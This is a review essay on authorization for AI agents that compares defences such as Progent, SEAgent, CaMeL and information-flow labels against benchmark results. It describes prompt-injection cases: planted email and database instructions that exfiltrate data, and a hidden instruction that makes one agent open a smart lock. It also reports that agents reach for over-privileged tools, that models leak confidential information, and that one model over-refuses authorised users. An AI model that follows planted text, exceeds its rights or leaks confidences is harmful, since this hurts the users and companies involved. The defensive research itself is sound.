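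On AgentDojo, Kodathala tested Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 of the banking cases. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes. But neither model had completed an attack even without a defence, so the gateway could not improve their scores. It also refused one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced utility without attacks from 100% to 80% for both models. A drop that large from one refused payment implies that the score came from only about five different tasks, so the loss of utility is as uncertain as the benefit.

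A list of known payees blocked those seven calls. Every identity check would have passed, because the calls prompted by the planted text came through the user's own session. Kodathala notes that identity determines the outcome only when the attacker is a different principal from the active user. That was true of the Tymshare accident but not of the GitHub leak.

The gateway also has no effect on calls that don't pass through it. Kodathala connected it to two agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools, without calling the gateway. An operator can scan the agent's configuration for such tools, or block every network route except the one through the gateway. Kodathala considers it safest to keep all secrets on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials.

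Kodathala is aiAuthZ's only author, so the same person built the gateway, wrote its policies and ran the tests. The code, policies and models' responses are public, so others can check them.

### Rights written for one task

Limiting an agent to what its job needs should help more on AgentDojo, where the attacker acts with the user's authority. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a crude version, in which the model chose its tools before reading anything an outsider could have written. This reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. In many cases the user's task only required tools for reading, so the agent lacked the tools the attacker needed to send or change something.

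Limiting an agent to a list of tools cannot stop every attack, because in 17% of cases the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that planted text could tell the agent to wait until the user requests something that requires the tool the attacker needs. Giving each job new rights would not prevent this if the model still had the text of earlier jobs in its context.

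Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit the arguments of each call as well as the tools. In their example, a user asks the agent to do whatever a particular email requests:

1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, to be posted on Slack. The model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. This widens the policy and requires approval.
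3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model now proposes allowing posts only to that name, which narrows the policy and takes effect immediately.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy does not allow the agent to send email, so Progent refuses the call.

If the planted instruction also deceived the model that writes the policy, that model might propose adding the tool for sending email. A conventional program compares the old and new policies and would detect that the new one allowed more, so the change would need approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

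Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, which acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. According to the May 2026 version of their paper, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report that the agent maintained its utility on both benchmarks. The first policy alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, which is 96% of the total reduction. Because that policy depends only on the user's request and the available tools, this is the best evidence so far for setting rights at the level of the job.

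The approver in these tests accepted every request to widen the policy. Shi and colleagues chose this to represent a careless user, which makes the result more impressive in one respect. But it also means nothing would have stopped a malicious widening once the policy-writing model had proposed it, so the 1.0% partly reflects how well GPT-4o resisted the planted text while writing policies. A stricter approver would remove that dependence but might also block legitimate work.

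Progent can also enforce fixed policies from the organisation, the developer and the user. If one of these policies explicitly permits a tool call, Progent allows it without checking the task's policy. Shi and colleagues used this in the AgentDojo tests to allow harmless read-only tools in every task. A company that wanted the fixed policies to provide the other two sets of the three-principal rule, with a strict intersection, would have to use them only for prohibitions.

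### Rules about where information came from

A mandatory access control system applies rules that users and programs cannot override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, a system of this kind for agents. The operator labels each tool by whether it reads outside content, whether it can change something and how serious the consequences could be. Labels on agents and databases show whether the operator trusts them. SEAgent records the path of information between tools and agents, and checks that path against its rules before each call.

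SEAgent's main rule against prompt injection refuses any call that could cause a moderately serious change if the call's path leads back to unverified outside content. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an agent without a defence, 0.8% with IsolateGPT (an earlier system that keeps tools in separate compartments) and 0% with SEAgent. In the Slack setting alone, the success rate fell from 84.1% to 0%. Ji and colleagues also planted instructions in databases that the agent consulted. These attacks succeeded 50% to 80% of the time without a defence and never with SEAgent.

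Reaching 0% may also mean blocking legitimate actions. Dana's invoices are outside content, so if the company labels them as unverified, SEAgent will block payment of the correct invoices as well as the inflated one. If the company labels them as trusted, SEAgent will allow payment of them all, including the inflated one.

Ji and colleagues measured utility on API-Bank, a collection of ordinary tool-use tasks without attacks, by counting how many calls matched the correct answer. They did not measure utility on AgentDojo, where the effect would be good to know because many of the tasks require the agent to read something and then act on it.

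| Tools the task needs | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of these tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment, the same pattern as reading an invoice before paying it. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, although anyone can edit it. In a second test, with the original multi-step conversations and SEAgent's memory system switched on, average accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% without a defence. For tasks with two tools, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

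SEAgent can also refuse a call based on the agent that started it. Ji and colleagues installed a search agent whose hidden instructions made it ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. Without SEAgent, the lock agent acted as a confused deputy and obeyed. SEAgent refused the call because the path to the lock began with an agent that the operator had not verified. Ji and colleagues tested only this one case because they knew of no large benchmark for such attacks. They argued from SEAgent's design that it separates users, but did not test this in an experiment. As with Progent, the system was evaluated by its own developers.

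### Too much authority without an attacker

The benefit of narrow rights also depends on what agents do when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026) ran 11 models through the 544 simulated scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Each scenario offered three tools with narrow rights and three with broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The narrow tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to their rights, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted every case in which the agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

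Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Small models had the highest rates, at 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Failed calls made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 35 after two narrow tools had failed. Not all of this behaviour is reckless, since a person might also try a stronger tool after two failures. But a company can't assume that an agent won't use rights it doesn't need.

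General safety training did not reliably reduce the use of overly broad tools. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests reduced its score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of overly broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically to choose narrow tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of overly broad tool use to 27.0% with little change in its results on general tests.

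*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), a follow-up from October, repeated all 544 scenarios with eight models. Adding each tool's privilege level and cost to its description reduced overly broad choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. For most models, the main effect was to delay the switch to a broad tool until the narrow ones had failed. Combining this information with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best result, the share of scenarios a model completed without a broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. These results are encouraging for the elastic least privilege that Parkinson and colleagues propose, which relies on models responding to prices, although showing a cost differs from enforcing a budget that can run out.

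*FORTIS* (2026) found a similar pattern when models chose from libraries of skills. When a request covered several items, models tended to choose a tool with access to all of them, even though they could have used a narrower tool on each item in turn.

An enforcement point can restrict what an agent does by removing its broad tools, but only if it covers every route to the same result. Chen and colleagues' AuthorityLens study, which measured what Codex could do without approval, also examined OpenCode and Gemini CLI using the same 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. OpenCode's planning mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool. The agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes without approval, because it could use the command shell or pass the work to another agent. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell, and it reduced the possible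 outcomes from 552 to 76.

Chen and colleagues also found that adding agents doesn't necessarily divide authority among them. In all three Codex modes, an assistant started by the main one had just as much authority. Giving the new assistant its own identity would make a company's logs clearer, but the assistant could still do as much damage as the main one. AuthorityLens does not measure how often attacks succeed or how much useful work an agent completes. Chen and colleagues were examining other people's products, though, while aiAuthZ, Progent and SEAgent were tested by the people who built them.

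### An experiment that separates the three identities

None of these studies isolates the effects of user, agent and job identity within one system. Kodathala's nine incidents come closest to isolating the effect of user identity, Shi and colleagues' first policy that of job identity, and Ji and colleagues' smart lock that of agent identity. But these three studies use different attacks, models and rules, so subtracting one result from another would be meaningless. Zhang's tests of Agent libOS removed several protections one at a time, but none of them was a check on the user's rights.

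Researchers could test this directly by building one enforcement point with separate checks for the user, the agent and the job, each of which can be switched on or off. They would then run the same attacks, with the same model and tools, against all eight combinations. For example, switching off only the user check would show which attacks the other two miss, and running it alone would show what it can stop by itself.

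Those two results could differ greatly because the checks overlap. In Dana's case, the user and agent checks mattered only because the job's template was loose. The experiment should therefore include both exact and loose templates, written by people who haven't seen the attacks.

It would also need several kinds of attack:

- an outsider plants text in something the user is allowed to read;
- a user asks a shared agent for data that only another user may see;
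- planted text requests something that the user may do but the company forbids the agent to do;
- text from one job tries to use the rights of another job that is running at the same time.

AgentDojo could supply tasks and tools for the first kind, but the others require more users, agents with their own restrictions and overlapping jobs. The researchers should report each kind separately, because user identity would look useless in a benchmark with only outsiders' attacks and essential in one with only curious colleagues. They should also report utility for all eight versions on the same tasks.

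The number of attempts also matters. If an attack fails in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence and assuming the attempts are independent. If it fails in all 300 attempts, that limit falls to about 1%. Tests should also let attackers change their text after seeing what the system refuses.

Even this experiment would measure the effect of three sets of rights rather than three identities. Software could work out which rights all three sets share when the job starts and put them into one anonymous credential, which would block the same calls until one of the sets changed. Comparing that credential with one that names Dana, the agent and the job would show what the names add. The researchers could withdraw one of Dana's rights halfway through and see whether the calls that depend on it stop. Afterwards, they could give the service's log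 to an investigator who hadn't seen the test and ask which person, agent and job had caused each payment.

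## What can a check on each call not see?

Dana's company also buys from Y, and Y emails to ask about terms for next year. Dana asks the agent to reply using the company's existing contracts. The agent opens the contract with X and quotes X's discount in its email to Y. Dana and the agent may both read X's contract and write to suppliers, and the job's rights include both operations because the task needs them. The enforcement point therefore allows both calls, and Y learns the discount its competitor gives.

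The three-principal rule checks one call at a time. If U ∩ A ∩ J includes both reading the contract and emailing Y, adding a fourth principal would help only if it lacked one of those rights entirely, and then the agent couldn't do the work. Budgets don't help either, because one read and one email use almost none of a budget.

Capabilities give the same result, since the job uses each of its two capabilities for the intended purpose. Roles come closer, because separation of duty can stop an agent from using a "contract reader" role and a "supplier correspondence" role at the same time. But as Parkinson and colleagues point out, the usual version checks only which roles are active now. The agent could drop the first role and activate the second while the contract is still in the model's context.

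An enforcement point can catch the leak only if it uses a record of the first call when it checks the second, as Muruaga's system does with its forbidden combinations. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that common policy engines are designed to decide each request independently, so something outside the engine has to keep that record.

### The Rule of Two

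The GitHub leak was also a sequence of permitted calls, with an attacker's text to set it off. Willison calls its three ingredients the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose forbids this kind of combination. It follows Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), under which an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

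- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

In Meta's main example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to collect the contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties.

| Properties kept | Restriction on the email assistant | Another of Meta's examples |
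|---|---|---|
| A and B | sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | a travel assistant that asks before every booking |
| A and C | has no real private data, as in a test environment | a research browser without the user's saved logins |
| B and C | reads only mail from trusted senders | an internal coding agent that filters its sources by author |

Dana's invoice job has all three properties, because outsiders write the invoices, the agent reads company records and it can make payments. Meta would require human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check. A fresh session could make the payments instead, but only if nobody carries the invoice text into it.

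The rule targets prompt injection, and Meta says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. The leak to Y can happen without an attacker. If Dana had typed the question about next year's terms herself, the session might have contained no untrusted text, and the agent could still have quoted X's discount.

### Removing the exits before the data arrives

Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session if the change is one-way. An agent might browse the web first and then lose its outside communication before it opens internal systems. Silverlock builds the same idea into the Agent Access Model as the Trust Ratchet, a mechanism that can remove a job's rights but never restore them. In his example of the nightly reconciliation, the ratchet works like this:

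1. The job starts in a state called Baseline, with all the rights in its template, including contact with the payment processor's support desk.
2. The agent requests the processor's report. The company's policy classifies it as protected, so the harness receives it but withholds it from the model.
3. The harness switches the job to a state called Restricted, which removes the connections to the processor and its support desk. Only the ledger reads and the summary remain.
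4. The harness stops any work that began under the old state, and the network closes the affected connections. Every enforcement point then confirms that it has adopted the new state. If one confirmation is missing, the report stays blocked.
5. The model receives the report and reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains planted text, which tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case.
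6. The agent tries to do so. The harness refuses, even though the original ceiling included the support operation, and the network separately refuses a direct connection.

The order of steps 3 to 5 matters because a job can do several things at once. If the model received the report first, another part of the job might send it out through a connection that was still open.

The summary needs its own protection because it is the only way data can still leave. A trusted program checks that the result contains only a status and totals, with no free text, and then stores it. The model gets an identifier for the stored result and can post only that result.

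In the example, the support operation exists to handle exceptions, but the agent will normally find an exception by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can no longer use the operation. A new job could contact support, but if it received the protected data, it would also start in the restricted state unless an authorised step had lowered the data's classification. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet policy blocks harmless work along with attacks.

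In Dana's case, the ratchet would remove the right to email Y as soon as the agent opened X's contract. That prevents the leak but also blocks any other reply to Y, including one that only confirms a delivery date. The ratchet works only if somebody has classified the contract as protected. Silverlock also warns that data can still leave through a compromised destination on the approved list, a summary format that allows too much, or a route that the enforcement points don't cover.

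### Following the data

The ratchet restricts the whole job because it doesn't track which later outputs depend on the protected data. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, tracks individual values instead. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with a plan that sends Bob a message about a meeting. Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the message.
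2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the channel's messages in a variable. The privileged model never reads them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address inherits the labels of the messages it came from. These labels are what CaMeL calls capabilities.
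5. Before the program sends the message, a policy inspects the labels on the recipient and the text, and allows or refuses the call.

Text planted in the channel can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore needs labels as well as two models, and a policy might therefore refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

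For Dana's email, the discount would carry a label naming the people who may read X's contract. Y isn't one of them, so the interpreter would refuse to send Y the discount. The program could still send Y a delivery date from Y's own order. Labels keep track of where each value came from, which a check on each call doesn't do, and they are more selective than a ratchet.

It is less clear how much work CaMeL prevents. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL prevented much more work. In its rerun of the released code, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it. Progent, the system that writes a policy for each task, and SecureClaw each completed 59. Under attack, CaMeL completed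 195 of 629 tasks and SecureClaw completed 356.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the same pattern. Every attack failed when CaMeL's policies were on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, attacks succeeded, including 138 of 141 in one category with the model MiMo-v2.5. Both papers favour a design other than CaMeL, and SecureClaw's rerun used an adapter that may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks. Still, two separate reruns found a large drop in completed tasks, so "comparable" performance looks optimistic for at least some configurations.

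*The LLMbda Calculus* also describes a task that CaMeL's separation of the plan from untrusted data can't handle. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that looped through the file and had a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. The plan for such a task is in the untrusted data, so nobody can separate the two. CaMeL's original evaluation included a similar case, in which a document told the agent to make a payment, and treated it as outside the threats the design addresses.

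### Where labels get lost between agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent summarised the result and passed it to a third agent, which sent messages.

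The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. That model wrote a program that messaged Julie and also leaked the data by emailing the attacker, even though every agent followed its own rules.

The remedy, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Because the last two averages are so close, the case for multi-CaMeL depends more on the attack the researchers built, which an attacker who knew the system could attempt. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was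 modest with the strongest models.

### Calls that never come

A check on each call also cannot detect that a required call was never made. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Each call the agent makes may pass the check, but the agent may still finish without closing or escalating one of the tickets.

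The CaMeLoT system checks CaMeL's program before the interpreter runs it. It maps every path the run could take, and a conventional verification tool tests each path against rules such as "if a ticket is open, it must eventually be closed". If a path breaks a rule, the tool returns that path and the model tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT can reject safe programs. It also needs a complete program in advance, which most agents don't produce because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last.

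### Alice, Bob and the shared agent

In Dana's contract, the wrong recipient was outside the company. An agent that serves a whole team can leak to its own users. Suppose Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not, and Alice privately asks the team's agent why a product launch in Germany has slipped. The agent reads the revenue forecast with her rights and explains that German sales fell by 12%, so finance has frozen the launch budget. Bob can learn this in several ways:

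- **Summaries.** The agent keeps a project summary for the team and adds the reason for the delay. Bob opens the summary, as he is entitled to.
- **Memory.** The agent remembers the explanation. When Bob asks whether to book his flights, it advises him to wait because of the budget freeze. It hasn't mentioned revenue, but Bob can guess.
- **Cached answers.** To save time, the software stores answers and reuses them for identical questions. Bob asks why the launch has slipped and receives the answer written for Alice.

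The agent read the forecast once, for Alice, and was right to do so. Bob's requests don't trigger another read. In the cached case, the agent may make no tool call, so the enforcement point has nothing to check. Silverlock calls such reuse an authorisation bug. It is the easiest of these leaks to fix, because the software can store the rights used to produce each answer and compare them with Bob's.

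The company could avoid all of them by limiting the agent to what Alice and Bob may both see. Alice then can't ask it about revenue, even in private. The agent loses more access as the team grows. If each of ten people could open a random 90% of the company's documents, all ten would have only about 35% in common (0.9¹⁰). Real rights overlap more than that, but one contractor with very few rights could still leave the agent able to read almost nothing, whoever is asking. And when Bob joins an existing team, the agent's memory may already contain things he isn't allowed to know.

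Keeping a separate session for each person preserves Alice's access. But the agent then can't use what Alice tells it to help Bob, and the team may have wanted a shared agent for that purpose.

### How well do models keep confidences?

If the enforcement point can't detect these leaks, the remaining protection is the model's judgement about what to tell whom. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement in simulated office work. It used the standard of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who receives it and in what setting.

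Each of the 125 scenarios has a sender, a recipient and a task, such as reporting to a manager or writing to a client. The agent searches the sender's emails, chats and meeting notes, then writes to the recipient. By default, it can find four pieces of information that the task requires and four that the recipient shouldn't get, such as the sender's lowest acceptable price in a negotiation. Another language model simulates the tools and judges which items the agent disclosed. Its judgments matched those of human judges 83% to 91% of the time.

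These are the two calls from Dana's contract case: a read the user may make, followed by a message the user may send. No scenario needs an attacker. Results for four of the nine models show the range:

| Model | Scenarios with at least one disclosure | Sensitive items disclosed | Required items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
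| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1's low disclosure rate is less impressive because it also left out almost half of the information the recipient needed. The models that conveyed more of the required information also tended to disclose more sensitive information.

Ordinary user behaviour made the problem worse. When the user named the sources to search without first removing sensitive ones, GPT-5 disclosed sensitive information in nearly twice the share of scenarios and conveyed less of the required information. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut the disclosure rate only from 27.8% to 21.3%, and reduced the share of required items it conveyed from 93.0% to 81.0%. More reasoning helped slightly, but the larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones.

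The rates don't measure how often agents leak in real offices, because Fu and colleagues put sensitive items into every scenario. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models, including newer ones, with several users at once. In one of its three tasks, the model guards a confidential resource such as a salary database. It is allowed to share the information with an HR director but not with an engineer, and some users lie about their authority or try to persuade the model to play a role. One score measures whether the model protects the information, and another measures whether it still helps the people entitled to it.

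| Model | Privacy score | Usefulness to authorised users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected nearly all the information, partly by failing to help people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 did fairly well at both protecting information and helping those people. Models also tended to protect privacy less well as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test before deployment could make a company too confident.

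The other two tasks were handling conflicting instructions and scheduling meetings. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed, and 86.8% when they disagreed and it had to follow the one with more authority. The best model found a valid meeting time in 80.1% of cases.

The scenarios and users were synthetic, and another language model played the users in the salary and scheduling tasks. The models' interfaces had only one slot for user messages, so the researchers wrote each speaker's name into the text. A real system could verify each speaker's identity outside the model, as aiAuthZ does with signed messages, which would defeat some of the lies. But the model could still tell a correctly identified Bob something it had learned from Alice.

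### Can labels survive the model?

An obvious response is to label Alice's forecast, as CaMeL labels a variable. Surapani and colleagues say a decision needs two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the information came from. The three-principal rule uses only the first. Silverlock suggests labelling everything in a shared agent's context with the rights under which the agent obtained it. The software would compare those labels with Bob's rights before data enters the context, and again before an answer leaves it.

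The difficulty is what label to give the answer. An ordinary program's instructions show which inputs affect which outputs. A language model reads everything in its context together, and nobody can yet reliably trace a sentence back to its sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that software can currently only assume that the output carries the labels of every input. In terms of who may read an answer y based on inputs x₁ to xₙ, that means

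readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

Suppose the agent has 20 documents in its context, 19 open to the whole team and one open only to Alice. Bob asks for the launch venue's address, which is in one of the 19, and the software refuses because Alice's document was in the context too. As a session continues, the set of people allowed to read the agent's output can shrink but never grow. CaMeL reduces this problem because each call to the quarantined model includes only the values the program passes, but a program that passes all 20 documents in one call has the same problem.

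Researchers have tried to make the rule less strict. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method that identifies which inputs influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer was about as useful and could carry a less restrictive label. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead attaches a confidence score to each possible influence, including cases like Bob's flight advice, where a source affects the agent's decision without appearing in its words.

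Even with a score, the company must decide how much risk to accept. If the software estimates a 5% chance that Bob's answer reflects the forecast, letting the answer through may be reasonable for a launch date but not for a planned takeover. An attacker who can ask repeatedly may also find a wording that gets a low score.

Regeneration seems more promising for a shared agent, and it doesn't require tracing if the software selects inputs by who may read them instead of by whether they influenced the answer. When Bob asks a question, the software starts a fresh context with only the documents and memories he may see, so the strict rule doesn't block his answer. The company pays for a separate run for each reader, and Alice and Bob may get different answers to the same question. The labels on stored memories must also be correct, so each label must reflect everything the model had read when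 it wrote that memory.

This can't help when Bob needs a conclusion drawn from data he may not see. He has to know whether to book his flights, and the answer depends on the forecast. Somebody with the authority must release that one conclusion. Zhang's information-flow check in Agent libOS lets a person approve one exact piece of content for one recipient, once, while the source keeps its label. Alice could approve the sentence "Don't book before March" for Bob, but she would have to judge for herself what he could infer from it.
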